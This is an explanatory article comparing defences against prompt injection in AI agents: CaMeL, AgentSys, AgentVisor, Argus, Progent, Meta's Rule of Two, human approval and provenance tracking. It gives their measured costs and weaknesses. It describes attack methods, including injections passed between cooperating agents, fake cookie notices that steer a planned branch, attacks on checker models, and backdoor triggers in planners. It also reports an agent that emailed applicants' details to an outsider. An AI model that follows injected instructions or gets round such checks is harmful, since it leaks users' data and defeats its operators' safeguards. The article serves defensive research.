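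In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They report getting past all 12, most of them more than 90% of the time. A later version of SecAlign offered "essentially no protection". They conclude that nobody should call a defence robust just because it withstood a fixed set of attacks.

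Training may still help defend against prompt injection. Image-recognition models became more robust when developers generated new attacks against them during training. OpenAI's use of its automated attacker, GPT-Red, in training seems closer to that approach than to training on a fixed list of attacks, which may help explain why its newer models resist injection better.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, a system that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2025, treats any model that reads outside text as possibly misled and limits the effects that model can have. It therefore doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

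1. A planning model reads the user's request but none of the user's email. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the email and stores it. The planning model never sees what the email says.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and looks for Bob's address. The interpreter accepts only an answer in the form of an email address.
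4. The interpreter records that the address came from the email. An outsider may have written the email, so the interpreter marks the address as untrusted too.
5. Before it sends anything, the interpreter checks a policy. The policy might allow a message to any address the user already knows, and require the user's approval for a new one.

Suppose the email also contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The program has no forwarding step, and the model that reads the instruction has no tools to carry it out. The attacker could still get that model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. Willison's earlier two-model design had this weakness because it separated the models without tracking where each value came from. In CaMeL, the altered address is still labelled untrusted when it reaches the policy check.

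The protection in the last step depends on someone writing a good policy and keeping it up to date. CaMeL also handles some tasks badly. If the user asks the assistant to do everything on a to-do list in an email, the planning model can't write the program without the list's contents.

### What CaMeL costs

In Wen and colleagues' test with GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 30.7% to zero. But the agent completed 30.0% of ordinary tasks, less than half the share it completed without CaMeL, and used about seven times as many tokens.

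GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, and CaMeL needs a capable planner because the planner has to write working code for data it has never seen. CaMeL reduces the performance of stronger models less. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models on professional tasks that a team of agents shared. CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers first had to add a description of each tool's output format, because the planner couldn't see the tools' results.

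Peters-Gill and colleagues measured security on a version of AgentDojo adapted for teams of agents. CaMeL cut the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2% on average, but nearly all of the improvement came from two older models. The rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 had a rate of zero without any defence. A fixed benchmark can measure CaMeL's drawbacks for a model like GPT-5.5, but not whether it improves security. The researchers warn that adaptive attacks might still work against GPT-5.5.

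The attacks that still worked exploited the way agents pass work to each other. In one demonstration, a coordinating agent asked a database agent for details of job applicants, then asked a third agent to send them to a colleague. An injection in the database had no effect on the first two agents, because CaMeL kept it away from their planners. But the coordinator included the database's text in its message to the third agent, whose planner treated the whole message as its user's request. The third agent therefore emailed the applicants' details to an outsider as well as to the colleague. After the researchers made agents send instructions and data separately, none of the 949 attacks on each model succeeded, but the share of professional tasks completed fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average.

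This design is harder to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen, since they normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a program with a branch for each expected situation. The programs averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo. The strongest models kept at most 57% of their normal performance.

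### Keeping the agent flexible

Other designs let an agent change its plan as it works but limit the outside text that can influence it. AgentSys, by Wen and colleagues, addresses the problem of injections staying in the agent's context for every later decision. In tasks with four tool calls, injections against an undefended agent worked 60.5% of the time when placed in the first tool result, 15.4% in the second and 5.9% in the third.

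In AgentSys, the main agent never reads a tool's raw output. Before each call, it specifies what it needs, such as a list of colleagues' names and email addresses. A temporary worker agent reads the output and returns only those items. If the worker tries to use another tool that could change something, a separate model compares the proposed action with the user's request. If that model rejects the action, AgentSys strips the output of anything that looks like an instruction and lets the worker try again.

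The attack success rate fell from 30.7% to 0.8%. The agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before but used about four times as many tokens. Against an automated attacker that revised its text after each failure, the rate rose to 2.1% overall and 6.9% in the banking tasks. An attacker can still hide text inside a permitted item, such as a name, and a stronger attacker might exploit this more effectively.

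Ying and colleagues' AgentVisor adds a supervising model that checks each proposed tool call, without changing the agent itself. The supervisor receives the operator's instructions, the user's request and a short record of earlier actions, but not the outside text. It checks whether the tool suits the agent's role, whether the action serves the user's request, and whether details such as the recipient match what the user specified. If a check fails, the supervisor sends the agent the reason, and the agent gets one chance to correct the action. The corrected action runs without another check, though the agent writes it without receiving the raw outside text again.

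AgentVisor cut the success rate of the strongest attack on GPT-4o from 45.1% to 0.7%. The six other attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time even without a defence, so they provide little evidence of how well AgentVisor works. The agent completed no fewer ordinary tasks with the defence, but they took 1.4 times as long. When the supervisor could only block actions, the agent completed 13.3% of users' tasks under attack, compared with 66.7% when the agent could correct an action and try again.

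Kashyap and colleagues' Argus works in the kernel, the core of the operating system. An agent has to go through the kernel to open a file, start a program or connect to a server, even when it is following an injection. Argus records the user's request and checks these operations against it. Fixed rules decide the clear cases, and a small language model decides the rest. Argus blocks only the offending operation and tells the agent, which can then find another way to do its task. After ten interventions, Argus ends the session.

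The researchers ran each attack scenario five times and counted it as a success for the attacker if any run worked. Argus lowered the success rate for all four models they tested. For GPT-5.1, it fell from 97.3% to 38.9%. These percentages can't come from the same number of scenarios, since the first fits 108 out of 111 and the second 49 out of 126. But the improvement is real, because even if Argus had blocked every attack in the 15 extra scenarios, the success rate in the other 111 would be only 44%.

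Argus did well against attacks that ran unusual commands but poorly against those that used ordinary file reads, searches or web requests. With three of the models, it stopped only 20% to 47% of these more ordinary attacks. The false alarm rate also depended on the model. Argus raised no alerts in harmless runs with GPT-5.1, but it did in 27.9% of those with GLM-5.2.

| Defence | Model | Attack success, without → with | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with | Added cost | Tested by |
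|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% → 0% | 63.5% → 30.0% | 7.4 times the tokens | Wen and colleagues |
| AgentSys | GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% → 0.8% | 63.5% → 64.4% | 4.0 times the tokens | Wen and colleagues |
| AgentVisor | GPT-4o | 45.1% → 0.7% | 85% → 85% | 1.4 times the time | Ying and colleagues |
| CaMeL | GPT-5.1 | 97.3% → 45.2% | 98.4% → 77.0% | Not given | Kashyap and colleagues |
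| Argus | GPT-5.1 | 97.3% → 38.9% | 98.4% → 98.2% | 21 milliseconds to start | Kashyap and colleagues |
| Argus | Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% → 0% | 96.8% → 96.8% | 21 milliseconds to start | Kashyap and colleagues |

The start-up time for Argus leaves out any delay while its language model judges an operation.

CaMeL stopped every attack in one test but only about half in another. In the second test, the agent ran commands on a real computer. In 15 of the 126 scenarios, the hostile text was in the user's own request, which CaMeL trusts by design. Those 15 scenarios can explain at most 12 percentage points of the 45.2% attack success rate. How the researchers adapted CaMeL to this kind of agent may explain some of the rest. The inventors of each new defence in the table also ran the tests, and each team's own system performed best overall. An independent test of all four defences on one current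 model, with the same adaptive attacker, would be better evidence than any row in the table.

### Permissions and the Rule of Two

An operator can also restrict what the agent is able to do. Progent, a system described in *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), reads the user's request before the agent sees any outside text and writes a policy that allows only what the task needs. For example, an agent asked to summarise a report could not send email. In Wen and colleagues' test, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 30.7% to 7.2% and hardly affected ordinary tasks. It helps less when the attacker wants to misuse a tool that the task needs.

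Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a simple way to set permissions. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

To steal data through an agent, an attacker normally needs the agent to be able to read untrusted input, access the data and send it out. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these abilities unless a person or another reliable check supervises it.

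An email agent that summarises the inbox and writes replies has all three. Its developer could remove A by letting the agent read messages only from trusted senders, or remove B by running it without private data, which is useful for testing but not for managing an inbox. The most practical choice is usually to restrict C, so that the agent can write only to trusted recipients or must ask the user to check each draft. The user still gets summaries of all their email, but an injection could make a summary misleading, which Meta says the rule doesn't cover.

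For a coding agent inside a company, Meta suggests restricting untrusted input. The agent can change important systems, but a filter admits only text by trusted authors, and staff can let in text that the filter wrongly excludes. A public project can't use such a filter if it wants its agent to read bug reports from strangers. It could instead run the agent on an isolated machine without secret keys and have a developer review the code the agent writes before anyone uses it.

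An operator could easily misapply the rule. Cline's sorting agent appeared to have only A and C, because its route to the publishing credentials was indirect. Even without such a route, an agent with only A and C can do harm, for example by deleting files or writing a patch with a security flaw.

A trading agent that follows social media also has all three properties, since it reads strangers' posts (A), controls an account (B) and places orders (C). Limiting it to prices and official company filings would largely remove A, but then it couldn't trade on breaking news. A separate account with a small balance reduces B without removing it. Restricting C means asking the customer to approve each trade, as the agents in Robinhood's own app do by default. Approval helps against an injected order the customer never wanted, but much less against a false report of an arrest, because the customer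 may believe the report and approve the trade.

### When people approve by habit

Most of these designs send difficult cases to a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

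A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. The blog Hyrax reports that Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6%, while an automatic classifier caught 89%. The testers blocked about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic has an interest in this result because it wants customers to let its agents run longer without interruption, but the decline within a session would be expected from fatigue.

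Some approval requests are hard to judge even for an attentive user. A request to run a setup script looks routine, for example, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports it examined. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't explain the action well enough.

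Asking for approval less often may therefore make each request more effective. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of labels as CaMeL to decide when an agent should ask. Anything derived from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted, and the agent asks only when untrusted data could influence an important action. In tests on AgentDojo, even a basic version needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals than an agent that asked before every important action, while completing as many tasks.

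They argue that this should change how people judge the loss of usefulness from systems like CaMeL. Earlier studies found that such systems completed up to 30% fewer tasks. But those studies gave the protected agent no human help and compared it with an unprotected agent that could take any action without asking. In practice, a cautious operator would make the unprotected agent ask before every important action.

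The researchers' own agent, Prudentia, can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If a trustworthy email contains ten tasks, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. The researchers assumed in their tests that users would approve harmless requests, and didn't measure whether users would reject a hostile one. A user who vouches for a hostile email without reading it carefully would authorise everything it asks for, so asking for approval less often is safer only if users read more carefully when asked.

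### False facts and poisoned data

As the refund example showed, separating instructions from data doesn't stop an agent from acting on a false fact. AgentSys could turn the fraudulent email into a well-formed record of an approved payment, and nothing in that record would show the main agent that it was false. A fixed plan has the same weakness. If a trading program is written to sell when a chief executive is arrested, a false report of an arrest triggers the sale without changing the program.

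Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering" and demonstrated it on agents that browse the web. Their agent's plan included a step for closing cookie notices, so when an advertisement imitated one, the agent clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. The researchers propose checking what the agent sees on the screen against the page's code, or asking a second model to confirm it. They also designed an attack on each check. One made the page's code describe the fake notice as genuine, and the other altered the advertisement's pixels so that the first model's answer would look plausible to the second. They expect any such check to reduce the risk but not to guarantee safety.

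Cross-checking works best when an attacker can't influence both sources. Two news accounts that repeat the same false post provide no more evidence than one. In the trading experiments, some arrangements that combined several analysts' reports resisted false news better, but the results also depended on the direction of the trade.

A provenance record shows where a piece of data came from and who has changed it. *CaMeLoT* (2026), an extension of CaMeL, uses such records to determine how far to trust a calendar entry. It treats the description as trusted only if the user is known to have written it. The ROPE system, also described in *Evolution Under Fire*, applies a similar rule to the details of sensitive actions. For example, an agent could pay a bank account only if the number came from the user, a source the user had explicitly authorised or an official record.

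Checking where data came from would stop an agent from paying an account number it found in a stranger's email. It wouldn't help if an attacker had changed the number in the company handbook and the operator had listed the handbook as an official record. To catch that, the company would also need to know who last edited the entry. A record of origin also wouldn't have exposed the false White House report of 2013, because it came from the Associated Press's real account.

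Agents also have to keep labels on what they save to memory. If an agent reads a stranger's email, saves a note about it and later treats the note as its own knowledge, the email's text becomes trusted in much the same way as the database text in Peters-Gill and colleagues' demonstration. Keeping the email's label on the note would prevent this, though the agent could then do less with what it remembers.

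Poisoned training data is harder to handle this way, because a model's answers don't show which documents shaped them. CaMeL might block some backdoors by accident, because a trigger on a web page would never reach the planning model, and the model that read the page would have no tools. But Kolluri and colleagues note that such designs assume the planning model is trustworthy. If the trigger were a phrase that users often typed, a poisoned planner could write a harmful program from the start.

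When an agent can't check a fact, a spending limit can still cap the loss, but it has to cover the total as well as each payment. With a limit of $500 per refund and 20 refunds a day, an attacker who went unnoticed for three days could take $30,000. A daily limit of $1,000 in total would reduce that to $3,000. Small frauds would still get through, since almost any limit would allow a payment like the $3 requested on the fake licence page that Zscaler found.

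Limits on individual accounts do less to protect a market. In the earlier example, false news led 9,300 agents to spend $1,360 each on a small company's shares, which raised the price by an estimated 4%. If a broker capped each order at $170, the total would fall from $12.6 million to about $1.6 million. By the same rule of thumb, the price would still rise by

5% × √(1.6 / 20) ≈ 1.4%

Each customer would have an eighth as much money at risk, but the price change would be about a third as large, because price changes shrink more slowly than orders do.
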